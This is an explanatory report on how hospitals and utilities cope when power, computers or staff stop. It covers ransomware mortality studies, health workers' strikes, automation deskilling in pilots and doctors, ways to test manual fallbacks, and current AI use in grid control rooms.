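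## What happens to patients when a hospital's systems or staff stop?

The danger to patients depends on whether a hospital loses its electricity, its computers or its staff. Generators and batteries get hospitals through most power cuts. Staff can switch to paper when the computers fail, but it is a poor substitute. When US hospitals suffered ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment, patients already on the wards became about a third more likely to die there. Most studies of health workers' strikes have found no rise in deaths, but deaths did rise during nurses' strikes in New York.

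### Generators and fuel

When the mains supply fails, an automatic switch starts the hospital's diesel generators and connects the essential circuits to them, typically within 10 to 15 seconds. Until then, batteries power equipment that can't tolerate even a short break, such as computers and operating lights. The generators usually supply only part of the building. Intensive care, operating theatres and emergency lighting get priority, while some scanners, lifts and air conditioning may stay off.

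After that, the limit is fuel:

Hours of running = usable fuel / fuel burned per hour

A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres for each kilowatt-hour, so a hospital drawing 1,000 kilowatts uses about 270 litres an hour. A 10,000-litre tank would last 37 hours. The hospital would need about 32,000 litres, or deliveries along the way, to run for the five days that the British restoration standard allows.

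During the blackout of 28 April 2025, Spanish hospitals ran on generators, kept emergency and intensive care going, and postponed much of their planned work. Almost all of Spain had power again within 19 hours, so a hospital with working generators and a day's fuel could manage without refuelling. The excess-mortality studies count deaths at home and in hospital together, so they can't show how much safer hospital patients were than people at home.

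Hospital generators can fail together from a single cause, as Fukushima's did. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Bellevue Hospital in New York had generators on its 13th floor, but the pumps that sent fuel up to them were in the basement, which flooded. Staff and soldiers carried fuel up the stairs until the hospital could move its patients out. Nearby, NYU Langone lost most of its backup power and evacuated about 300 patients during the storm. Nurses carried newborns from intensive care down the stairs, squeezing air into their lungs by hand.

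### Ventilators and infusion pumps

An intensive-care ventilator normally sounds an alarm and switches to an internal battery when it loses mains power. The battery may last from half an hour to several hours, depending on the ventilator model and the battery's age. That is long enough for the generators to start or, if they don't, for staff to fetch another machine.

If the ventilator stops altogether, a valve opens to let in room air, but this helps only patients who can breathe unaided. For the others, somebody has to disconnect the machine and squeeze a self-inflating bag. A trained nurse can start within seconds, without electricity. But each patient needs one person, so a unit with 20 ventilated patients would need 20 people, and more to relieve them when they tire. Takeover time may therefore be far too long for the last patients, even though it is very short for the first few.

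Infusion pumps push drugs into a vein at a set rate, and their batteries typically last several hours. A pump that runs out of power stops and holds the line shut, because an open line could let the whole bag run in at once. Whether this is a safe state depends on the drug. A patient can usually miss an hour of antibiotics. But noradrenaline, which keeps up the blood pressure of patients in shock, wears off within minutes, and their blood pressure may then collapse.

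Losing the network is usually less dangerous for these machines than losing power. Most keep running on the settings that staff last entered at the bedside. But an infusion pump may stop receiving orders from the electronic record, and a monitor's alarm may sound only in the patient's room. A nurse who was watching a dozen patients on one screen then has to walk from room to room to check on them.

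*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of problems during these attacks from 59 published studies and 184 Reddit posts. When patients' call buttons failed, some nurses handed out bells and whistles. Other staff described deaths that happened while failed paging or door locks kept them from reaching a doctor. One post alleged that a baby died after a monitor picked up the mother's heartbeat and staff took it for the baby's. Clinicians on the team screened the posts for relevance, but that doesn't establish what happened in any of these cases. The posts are better evidence of the kinds of problems that can occur than of their frequency.

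### Working on paper

Hospitals keep *downtime procedures*, which are written plans for working without their information systems. They differ in detail, but most include steps like these:

1. Staff find the latest saved copy of each patient's medicines and allergies, often on a separate computer that stores copies for this purpose.
2. Doctors write their orders on paper forms, and nurses chart by hand.
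3. Runners carry samples and orders to the laboratory and pharmacy, and bring the results back.
4. Radiologists read scans on the scanner's own screen because they can't send the images anywhere.
5. Nurses open the drug cabinets with a key or an override and write down what they take.
6. Managers postpone operations that can wait and ask ambulance services to take new patients elsewhere.

When the systems return, somebody has to type in everything from the paper, while also caring for patients.

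Hospitals that switch to paper can still record orders, but they lose much of the speed and checking that their computers provided. In the reports gathered by Straw and colleagues, one emergency worker described a four-hour delay for troponin, a blood test for heart attacks. Laboratory staff found more specimens labelled with the wrong name or case number. If staff missed an allergy when a patient was admitted, nobody on the ward was likely to catch it later. Surgeons couldn't see earlier scans, and one French hospital cancelled operations because it could no longer trace which instruments it had sterilised.

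Cancer treatment suffered especially because it depends on records of earlier doses. Some clinicians had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. At one cancer centre, infusion visits initially fell by 63%, and staff rationed chemotherapy according to how close patients were to organ failure and how much pain they were in. Slower harms, such as pressure ulcers, are easier to miss. After an attack in Ireland, the share of hip-fracture patients who developed them in hospital rose from 2.1% to 3.1%.

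Most of this would be tolerable for an afternoon, but when a successful cyberattack forces a hospital into downtime procedures, they last more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on a later software failure. Attacks also often start at a bad time. KFF Health News' *What One Hospital's Slow Recovery From a Cyberattack Means for Patients* reports that the chief executive of Johnson Memorial Health in Indiana was called about an attack at three in the morning, just after a surge of COVID-19 patients. The attackers had left a ransom note on every server.

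A short outage does less damage than a long one. The WannaCry attack hit English hospitals in May 2017, and a researcher found a way to stop its spread the same day. The infected hospitals had 6% fewer admissions that week and cancelled 13,500 outpatient appointments, according to *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*.

### What ransomware does to death rates

*Hacked to Pieces* (2026) is the main study of deaths during ransomware attacks. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay built a database of attacks on US health care providers from 2016 to 2021 and linked it to hospitals' bills to Medicare, the public insurance for Americans over 65 and some disabled people. They counted 74 attacks on 163 hospitals in an earlier draft with the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay).

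Hospitals treated 17 to 24% fewer patients in the first week of a ransomware attack, and patient numbers recovered within three weeks, according to the published abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

Deaths are harder to compare. Patients who are in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have recently gone home, so their death rate is higher even without an attack. Neprash and colleagues handled this by comparing two gaps:

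Effect of the attack = gap at attacked hospitals − gap at other hospitals

At attacked hospitals, the death rate of patients who were in hospital when the attack began was 3.95 percentage points higher than that of recent patients whose stay had already ended. At hospitals that had no attack, the corresponding gap was 2.77 points. The difference of 1.18 points is the estimated effect of the attack. Adjusting for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other differences raises the estimate slightly, to 1.27 points.

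The average death rate was 3.74%, so 1.27 points is a 34% increase, or about one extra death for every 79 patients on the wards when the attack began. The comparison hospitals were similar ones in the same state but outside the attacked hospital's region. A second comparison, with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later, gave an increase of 1.40 points, or 38%.

Straw and colleagues report that 69 to 76 Medicare patients died as a result, roughly one a month. That is less than one death for every two of the 163 hospitals, so hardly any hospital could have noticed the rise in its own figures. The true toll is presumably higher because the data cover only patients whose bills Medicare pays directly, which leaves out younger people with other insurance and older people in private Medicare plans.

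The draft's findings suggest that a lack of information and tests contributed more to the deaths than a lack of staff. The number of clinicians at work didn't change noticeably, but revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% in the first week. In the 31 attacks where news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care, deaths among patients already on the wards rose by 36 to 55%.

The death rate rose by about 13 to 15% among patients admitted during the first week of an attack, a smaller increase than among those already in the hospital. This may be because hospitals could send some difficult cases elsewhere before admitting them, while patients already in intensive care are much harder to move.

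### How firm is the estimate?

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 1.27-point estimate has a standard error of 0.44 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 2.1 points, or an increase of 11 to 57%. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowers the estimate only to 1.15 points, but its interval then barely includes zero.

The result also depends on the choice of comparison hospitals. The draft used all suitable hospitals in the same state outside the attacked hospital's region, and found a rise of 21% that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.07). The published version uses a smaller, matched group and finds a rise of 34%. Matching is a sensible improvement, since the attacked hospitals were larger and had higher death rates to begin with, but a result that grows by more than half between versions deserves some caution.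 The comparison with hospitals attacked later changed less, from 36% in the draft to 38% in print.

A more awkward finding in the draft is that deaths in hospital rose but deaths within 30 days didn't. The attacks may have partly changed where people died. For example, if staff couldn't arrange a transfer to a hospice, a dying patient would die on the ward. But many more people die within 30 days than during the hospital stay, so a real increase of about one percentage point could easily go undetected in the 30-day figures.

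Straw and colleagues also describe a study that found no difference in deaths between years with and without an attack. That is weak evidence against an effect, because a few bad weeks would barely change a yearly figure. Hospitals' incident reports don't resolve the question either, because staff usually file them on the computers that have stopped working. The attacks probably killed some patients, but the data can't support a figure as precise as a third.

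### Where the diverted patients go

Diverting ambulances protects an overloaded hospital only if another hospital can take the patients. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers two emergency departments near a group of hospitals that spent a month under attack. Visits to the two departments rose from 6,114 before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery, a 15% increase. More ambulances arrived, patients waited longer, and more of them left without being seen.

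Abouk and Powell found a similar shift after eight ransomware attacks in California between 2014 and 2020. Emergency visits and admissions fell at the attacked hospitals, while nearby hospitals took in more patients (reported in Gotkine, 2024, *Drop in ED visits, admissions seen in hospitals targeted by ransomware*).

The extra patients don't seem to have raised death rates much at neighbouring hospitals. The draft of *Hacked to Pieces* found no increase there, as did the published appendix. For patients already in other hospitals in the same region, Neprash and colleagues estimate a rise of 0.13 percentage points on a death rate of 4%, with an interval from about −0.2 to 0.4. That rules out an effect close in size to the one at the attacked hospitals. For the nearest hospital, the interval is three times as wide, so a serious increase there remains possible.

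An average over all patients can also hide harm to the few who can't wait. Straw and colleagues cite a study of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital and who were taken to hospitals next to one under attack. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. A few hospitals see only a small number of such patients in a month, so those percentages could vary widely by chance. The drop is still worrying, because it is so large and because a longer ambulance journey or a crowded emergency room would matter in a cardiac arrest.

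Diverting patients to other hospitals works less well in rural areas. Attacks disrupted rural and urban hospitals about equally, but the nearest unaffected hospital was four to seven times as far from an attacked rural hospital as from an attacked urban one.

### When a supplier's system fails

Diverting patients also fails if neighbouring hospitals have the same problem. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Technicians often had to restart the machines by hand, one at a time.

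*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet monitoring to detect which US hospital services went offline, and found disruptions at 759 hospitals. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. Outside monitoring can show that a service went down at the time of the outage, but not that CrowdStrike's update caused each failure. It also doesn't measure harm to patients, so the number of deaths, if any, remains unknown.

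The ransomware estimates are therefore a poor guide to a failure on this scale. They come from attacks in which most patients could go to a working hospital nearby. If hundreds of hospitals lost their records for three weeks at once, nearby hospitals would have no spare capacity, and deaths could rise more at each hospital than they did in those attacks.

A supplier's failure can also stop a hospital's work, even when the hospital's own computers are unaffected. On 3 June 2024, ransomware disabled the systems of Synnovis, which runs laboratories for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The hospitals still had power, staff and beds, but blood tests took far longer. Hospitals that can't quickly match a patient's blood have to give type O, which almost anybody can receive, and the country soon ran short of it.

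The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. The Independent reported more than 1,000 delayed cancer treatments and more than 1,000 postponed operations.

One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. The hospital's investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result. It attributed that wait to the attack, according to the statement reproduced by Patient Safety Learning (2025). The Independent reported the wait as the cause of death, which goes further than the hospital did. The case is still unusually good evidence for a single death, because investigators reviewed the patient's care in detail and identified the step that failed, which doesn't happen for most deaths during computer failures.

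### When the staff stop

In a strike, unlike a computer failure, the machines keep working but the staff leave. *The impact of health care strikes on patient mortality* (Essex, Weldon and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 studies of deaths in hospital during strikes. Patients were 0.91 times as likely to die during a strike as at other times, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 1.31.

The interval around that result runs from a 37% fall in deaths to a 31% rise, so it doesn't prove that strikes are harmless, though it is often taken as proof. The individual studies' results also differ far more than chance would explain, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. For outcomes other than death, *The impact of strike action on patient morbidity* (Essex, Milligan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 15 studies and also found mostly neutral or mixed effects, with slight harm in three.

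One of the 14 mortality studies, Gruber and Kleiner (2012), found a clear increase. It compared 43 hospitals in New York State, which had 50 nurses' strikes over two decades, with nearby hospitals that had none. Deaths in hospital rose by 18.3% during the strikes. This is consistent with the pooled result, since 18.3% lies well inside its interval.

Emergency cover could explain why New York differs from most of the other places. If somebody else treats the patients who can't wait, a strike mainly delays care that can. The review by Essex, Weldon and colleagues describes the arrangements for some of the strikes:

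| Strike | Who covered | Deaths in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Junior doctors, Barcelona, 9 days in 1999 | Experienced doctors staffed the emergency department | No significant difference |
| Junior doctors, England, 6 days in 2016 | Consultants covered wards and emergencies | No significant rise |
| Junior doctors, rural India, 69 days from 1991 | Hospital trained other staff in newborn care | No significant difference |
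| Nurses, Boston, 5 days in 2017 | Replacement nurses | No significant change |
| Doctors, Limpopo in South Africa, 20 days in 2010 | One hospital in the province kept emergency services | Rose as a share of admissions |
| Many professions, Mombasa in Kenya, 14 days in 2014 | Not described | Fell by 37.5%, while attendance fell by 67.2% |

The first four strikes had cover and no detectable rise in deaths, while Limpopo had little cover and a higher death rate. In Mombasa, the number of deaths fell, but deaths per patient nearly doubled (0.625 / 0.328 = 1.9), most likely because only the sickest people still came. Many others may have died at home, where the hospital didn't count them.

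A strike without emergency cover can look safe if only deaths in hospital are counted. Public doctors across Kenya stopped work for 100 days from December 2016, and neither their union nor the strikers made much provision for emergencies. *The impact of the nurses', doctors' and clinical officer strikes on mortality* (Kaguthi, Nduba and Adam, 2020) compared deaths at several hospitals before, during and after the strikes. Deaths in the public hospitals fell significantly during the doctors' strike, as one would expect if patients couldn't get in, whether or not they survived elsewhere.

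Counting deaths in a whole population avoids this problem. Ong'ayo, Ooko and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of strikes by health workers on mortality between 2010 and 2016*, followed everyone in a monitored area of Kilifi, on the Kenyan coast, through six strikes and found no obvious change in overall deaths. At the area's usual rate, about 320 people would have died during the 128 strike days, and chance alone could change that number by about 35 either way, so a rise of less than about a tenth would have been hard to detect. The result still suggests that a strike without full cover does not always cause a large increase in deaths.

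Emergency cover doesn't fully explain New York either. The hospitals there stayed open, and many hired replacement nurses. Gruber and Kleiner reported in an earlier version of their paper that hospitals with replacements did no better than those without. Replacements may not know, for example, where the ward keeps its equipment or which patient looked worse yesterday. When junior doctors strike, senior doctors who already work in the same building usually step in.

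Study size probably explains part of the difference too. The Boston emergency department sees about 46,000 patients a year, or roughly 630 in five days. Even if 1% of them died, that would be six deaths, and an increase like New York's would add only one, which is too few for any study of a single short strike to detect.

Emergency cover is a plausible reason why many strikes cause few deaths, but the evidence for it is limited. Most of the studies don't report how many people stopped work or who replaced them. The review also left out hospitals that took in patients from a nearby hospital on strike, where some studies suggest that deaths changed.

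Advance notice of a stoppage may matter as much as staff cover during it. A hospital that knows the date of a strike can postpone operations, send home patients who are fit to leave and arrange who will work. In Essex and colleagues' review, a US hospital that faced a 63-day strike by nurses and technical staff in 2019 had been warned and had made plans, and the death rate among its injured patients didn't change significantly. Ransomware gives no warning, so the wards are full when it hits, and deaths rise most among patients who were already admitted.

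## Can people still take over the controls?

People can take over an automated service only if several conditions hold at once, and automation tends to weaken some of them. Operators who rarely use the controls get little practice, and those who learned the work before it was automated eventually retire. Studies of pilots suggest that thinking skills fade faster than manual skills. The evidence that AI erodes doctors' skills is weaker.

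### What a takeover needs

Manual reversion needs five things:

- Controls that work without the network, such as a valve with a handwheel.
- Enough people within reach. One nurse with a hand-squeezed bag can keep one patient breathing, but not twenty.
- Current knowledge of the plant's state. At Fukushima, the operators of Unit 1 had no instruments to show whether its emergency cooling was running, and they closed a valve that they had just reopened.
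- Practised skill. An operator who corrects too much or too late can send a pressure or a water level swinging back and forth past its target.
- Time. At Richmond's water plant, no crew could have closed the valves by hand before the tanks overflowed.

People can take over only if all five conditions hold, so a surplus of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. Suppose each condition has a 90% chance of holding on the day of a stoppage, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The true figure would probably be higher, because a utility that keeps enough crews is also likely to train them. But it can't be higher than the chance of the least likely condition, so a utility gains little from more training if its staff have no handwheels.

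### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument that automation undermines its own fallback comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks that they can specify. Operators keep whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which includes rescuing the process when the automation fails.
2. By the time operators have to step in, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal operation would take.
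3. Skill at the controls depends on practice, and so does the ability to recall how the process behaves. The automation has taken that practice away.
4. Operators therefore face their hardest work when they are least prepared for it.

Experienced operators change a setting in a few smooth moves, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. Bainbridge argued that an operator who has only watched the process for years may have become a beginner again. That operator may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or their own clumsy correction.

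Even a skilled operator needs time to catch up with what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from a computer without warning can't prepare this way. Watching the screens beforehand is of limited help, because people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens.

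Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. This is a problem for graceful degradation, because if a system sheds functions in stages without alerting operators to each loss, they may take over late, when the plant is in worse condition.

The argument matters most for processes that have to keep running and that change over minutes or hours, such as grids, waterworks and hospital wards. Where stopping is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommended an automatic shutdown. Failures that unfold within seconds require an automatic response. If nobody can build a reliable one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge thought the process should not be built.

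Drills and simulators are usually proposed as a replacement for daily practice. Bainbridge partly agreed, and suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. A crude simulator can teach operators how a process generally behaves, but they need an accurate one to learn fast reactions. Operators can't rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. On this view, operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they hardly ever have to intervene.

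### What pilots forget

Airline pilots are a good test of the argument because they use automation every day and train regularly in simulators. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation.

The 16 pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills. While arriving at an airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 10% of cases when flying by hand and in 2% on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet only two of them said they ever practised with all the automation off.

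The pilots did much worse at the mental work. A flight computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and works out what comes next. Without it, only one pilot got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant navigation error. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach.

Casner and colleagues also disabled the warnings for faulty instruments without telling the pilots. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 still drifted off their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

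Seven of the pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the other nine on any of the three instrument failures. This is only weak evidence against the drills airlines ran at the time, because comparing seven pilots with nine could reveal only a large benefit. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, much the problem Bainbridge foresaw. Casner and colleagues still recommend more practice, including on computer-based simulators.

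The experiment found a weakness in these 16 pilots but couldn't show that their skills had declined, because nobody had tested them before they spent years flying with automation. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues describe, gives better evidence of a decline. Its pilots trained until they were proficient and then stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills lasted well, but they got significantly worse at tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track of where they were.

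Even hand skills fade somewhat. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016, *Flying the Needles*) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, kept less closely to the correct path than short-haul pilots did. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience, though the two groups may differ in other ways. The result is consistent with Casner's, because Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation and would have missed a small loss of precision. Gillen (2010, *Diminishing Skills?*) found that 30 airline pilots performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate when they flew basic manoeuvres without automation.

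Many airlines seem reluctant to let pilots practise manual flying on real flights. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a survey of just over 20 airlines by Sunjoo Advani, who runs a training consultancy. About 30% admitted knowing little about how well their pilots could fly by hand. Respondents said that some airlines forbid manual flying with passengers aboard, and that pilots avoid it because they fear monitoring software will flag their mistakes. Advani thinks simulators are useful but too easy, since they lack real weather, fatigue and surprise. The survey records opinions and policies, so it can't show how much pilots would improve with more practice on real flights.

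None of these studies tested people who run power grids or water plants. The closest parallel is probably the navigation and fault-finding in Casner's experiment. Control room staff also spend most of their time working out what state a system is in, deciding what to do next and judging which instruments to trust. If those are the skills that fade, grid operators would lose more of what their job requires than pilots, who can still hold a course by hand.

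### Doctors with the AI switched off

Evidence about AI itself comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced the software with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

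The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, so it would be surprising if they lost a fifth of their detection rate in three months. There are several other possible explanations:

- Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics took more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that some confounding probably remained.
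- The data don't include how long the doctors spent looking. Doctors in a busier clinic may look faster and miss more.
- Even with the AI on, the detection rate in the later months was 25.3%, below the old rate without it. That could mean that the doctors had come to rely on the software, but a change in patients or pace would explain it just as well.

The doctors also found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous sort, about as often as before. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the study, accepts that AI changes what doctors practise but denies that this is always harmful. Three of the study's researchers replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not to settle the question.

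A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
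| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the interval still includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that Okumura and colleagues also found no decline over three years at a single centre, though their team included developers of the software.

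The evidence that a few months of AI assistance makes doctors worse is weak. But the doctors in all these studies still steered the camera and looked at the images themselves. An operator supervising a fully automatic plant does far less of the work, so the reassuring results may not apply to plant operators.

Some loss of skill may also be worth accepting. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If that figure and the 6.0-point Polish loss are both right, detection improves overall as long as the AI is on for more than 43% of examinations (6.0 / 14.1). An average like that is a reasonable guide for cancer screening but a poor one for a city's water supply, where a lack of skill could kill people on the few days without automation.

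Van de Sande and colleagues accept that staff will get less practice at tasks that a machine does well. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the machine is off or wrong. They propose scheduling sessions with the AI off, and recording doctors' performance with and without it separately. A utility could do the same with its control room operators.

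### Norsk Hydro, 2019

In March 2019 ransomware hit 22,000 computers at the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, across 170 sites in 40 countries, according to DNV's *Frontline Insights*. The company isolated its plants and switched to manual operation as far as it could. It said at the time that the attack had caused no safety-related incidents, according to ITPro's *Aluminium manufacturer Hydro crippled by ransomware*. Security Affairs reported that staff manually ran the potlines, the lines of cells that produce molten aluminium and must operate around the clock.

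Much of the improvisation involved paperwork. According to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*, workers at one plant could find out what to make only from printed orders, so staff set up old computers from storage and bought nearly all the printers and paper at a nearby shop. Salespeople, whose own computers were down, put on safety gear and carried the orders to the factory floor. Elsewhere, former employees who knew the older processes came back to help, according to a BTW Media report that draws on Microsoft's account of the recovery.

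Even so, two days after the attack, the division that presses aluminium into shaped profiles was running at about half its normal capacity, according to BTW Media. Production at a large plant in Hungary was offline when Microsoft sent a specialist there, who stayed for three weeks, according to Microsoft's *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*.

Hydro had most of what people need to take over the controls. It had lost computers and networks, but it still had electricity, working machinery and its ordinary workforce. Paper records and returning staff supplied some of the missing knowledge. The company also had time, because its customers could wait for aluminium. Hospital patients can't wait for oxygen, and a city with 12 hours of stored water might run out before anyone could contact its retired operators.

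The number of retired staff who can help also falls over time. Hydro could call on people who remembered the older processes, but a company that had automated a generation earlier might not have found any.

### Who still remembers how

The same thing can happen inside a utility even when every post is filled. Diana Kelley, an executive at Noma Security, writes in CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity guidance paves the way for AI in critical infrastructure* that many power and water operators are already losing skilled workers to retirement. She gives no figures, so her remark is evidence of concern in the industry but not of the size of the problem.

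A simple model shows how quickly a utility could lose its knowledge of manual operation. Suppose it has 30 operators, evenly spread over 30-year careers, and automates its plant this year. One operator retires each year, and a newcomer who has never run the plant by hand takes the post. After 10 years, 20 of the original operators remain. After 20 years only 10 remain, and they have gone 20 years without practice unless the utility has arranged some. After 30 years the control room is fully staffed, but nobody in it has ever run the plant by hand.

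Bainbridge pointed out that early automated plants were "riding on" the skills of operators who had been manual workers, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. Total staff numbers are therefore a poor measure of whether people can take over. A more useful figure would be how many people on each shift have run the plant by hand within the past year.

### How to test a fallback

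Utilities can test whether their staff could take over in several ways, from a discussion in a meeting room to switching off the automation without warning. More realistic tests give stronger evidence but are riskier.

| Test | What staff do | What success shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a stoppage | The plan makes sense and people know their roles | Whether anyone can carry it out |
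| Walk-through | Go to every valve, switch and gauge in the plan | They can find and reach the controls | Whether the controls work |
| Simulator drill | Handle faults on a simulated plant | They can cope with the faults in the simulator | How they would do with real equipment or an unforeseen fault |
| Announced live test | Run part of the real plant by hand | The controls work, and this crew can use them | How an unprepared shift would do |
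| Live test over several days | Keep working by hand through shift changes | Crews can rest, hand over and keep records | How they would cope with a sudden stop |
| Unannounced switch-off | Take over with no warning | How long a takeover really takes | What would happen if power or telephones failed too |

Switching off the automation without telling the shift on duty can itself endanger customers, so managers should plan it carefully. At a waterworks, they could choose a day of low demand, fill the reservoirs first and warn the hospitals. They could also keep the automation on standby and agree in advance on the tank level at which it takes over again.

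A test of whether people can run a system without AI has to remove the AI completely. The test proves little if the AI keeps sending set points in the background, or if the crew's troubleshooting software relies on the same model. CISA and its partners advise owners to list every AI component and everything that relies on it, which would help managers find these hidden links. They also suggest that purchase contracts specify when AI features can be turned off and leave that control with the operator.

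One success is weak evidence. If a utility passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is:

Highest failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 10 successful unannounced switch-offs in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, and after 30 it could be nearly 10%. Few utilities will ever run 30. Utilities can learn more from each test by varying the shift, season and fault, and by recording how close the crew came to failing. The tests also give staff some of the practice they have lost through automation.

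CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need in an outage. They mainly recommend training, clear written procedures and AI outputs that people can check. They want staff to compare those outputs with other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or what they can see and hear. They also hope that involving operators in the AI's decisions will keep them trained. That may preserve some judgement, but Bainbridge warned that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking for themselves. Approving a set point also gives them no practice in holding a tank level by hand.

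The guide doesn't specify how often staff should run a plant manually. For grids, the ENTSO-E panel recommended joint restoration exercises at least every three years after the Iberian blackout. Grid operators use some of the same skills daily, so they won't forget everything between exercises. But pilots in the 1971 experiment began to lose similar skills within four months, so three years is a long gap.

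## How much of this does AI run now, and how is it meant to stop?

In the control rooms of large power grids, AI still mostly advises. It forecasts demand, flags odd readings and summarises reports, and people or older software decide what to do. AI issues commands mainly elsewhere, such as on some local power networks, in buildings' heating systems and in at least one large water plant. Operators have less information if an AI that advises them stops, but if an AI that controls equipment stops, a person or another system has to take over tasks such as setting valves.

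### Grid control rooms

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists only two areas in which the Texas grid operator, which supplies more than 27 million people, was using these technologies in August 2025. In the first, a pair of tools forecasts how much charge the state's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, up to a week ahead. In the second, a tool still in development looks for the faulty data behind strange market prices. None of these tools opens a breaker or changes a generator's output. Conventional optimisation software sets how much Texas power stations produce, and it runs automatically but doesn't learn from data.

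ERCOT could lose all of this without much danger. The forecasts average the results of seven kinds of model, so losing one kind leaves six. If all seven stopped, operators would still have live measurements, and would presumably keep more generators in reserve to cover their uncertainty. Staff already look for price errors without AI, using fixed rules. This is slow enough that some errors can go unnoticed for over six months, but a wrong price doesn't cut off anyone's power.

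California's grid operator is trying out an AI assistant called Genie, according to the Idaho National Laboratory report *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025). Genie helps staff go through large numbers of outage reports, many in free text, to work out how each outage affects the grid. If it stopped, staff would go back to reading the reports themselves, which they did until recently and so presumably still can.

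US control rooms also have some protection against losing a distant AI supplier. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US government energy laboratory, says its control-room AI has to run on the operator's premises, with no cloud service, because of the security rules for the North American grid. ERCOT is less absolute, describing a "limited ability" to use the cloud until the definitions in those rules change. Either way, a failure at an AI company's data centre should not affect these control rooms today.

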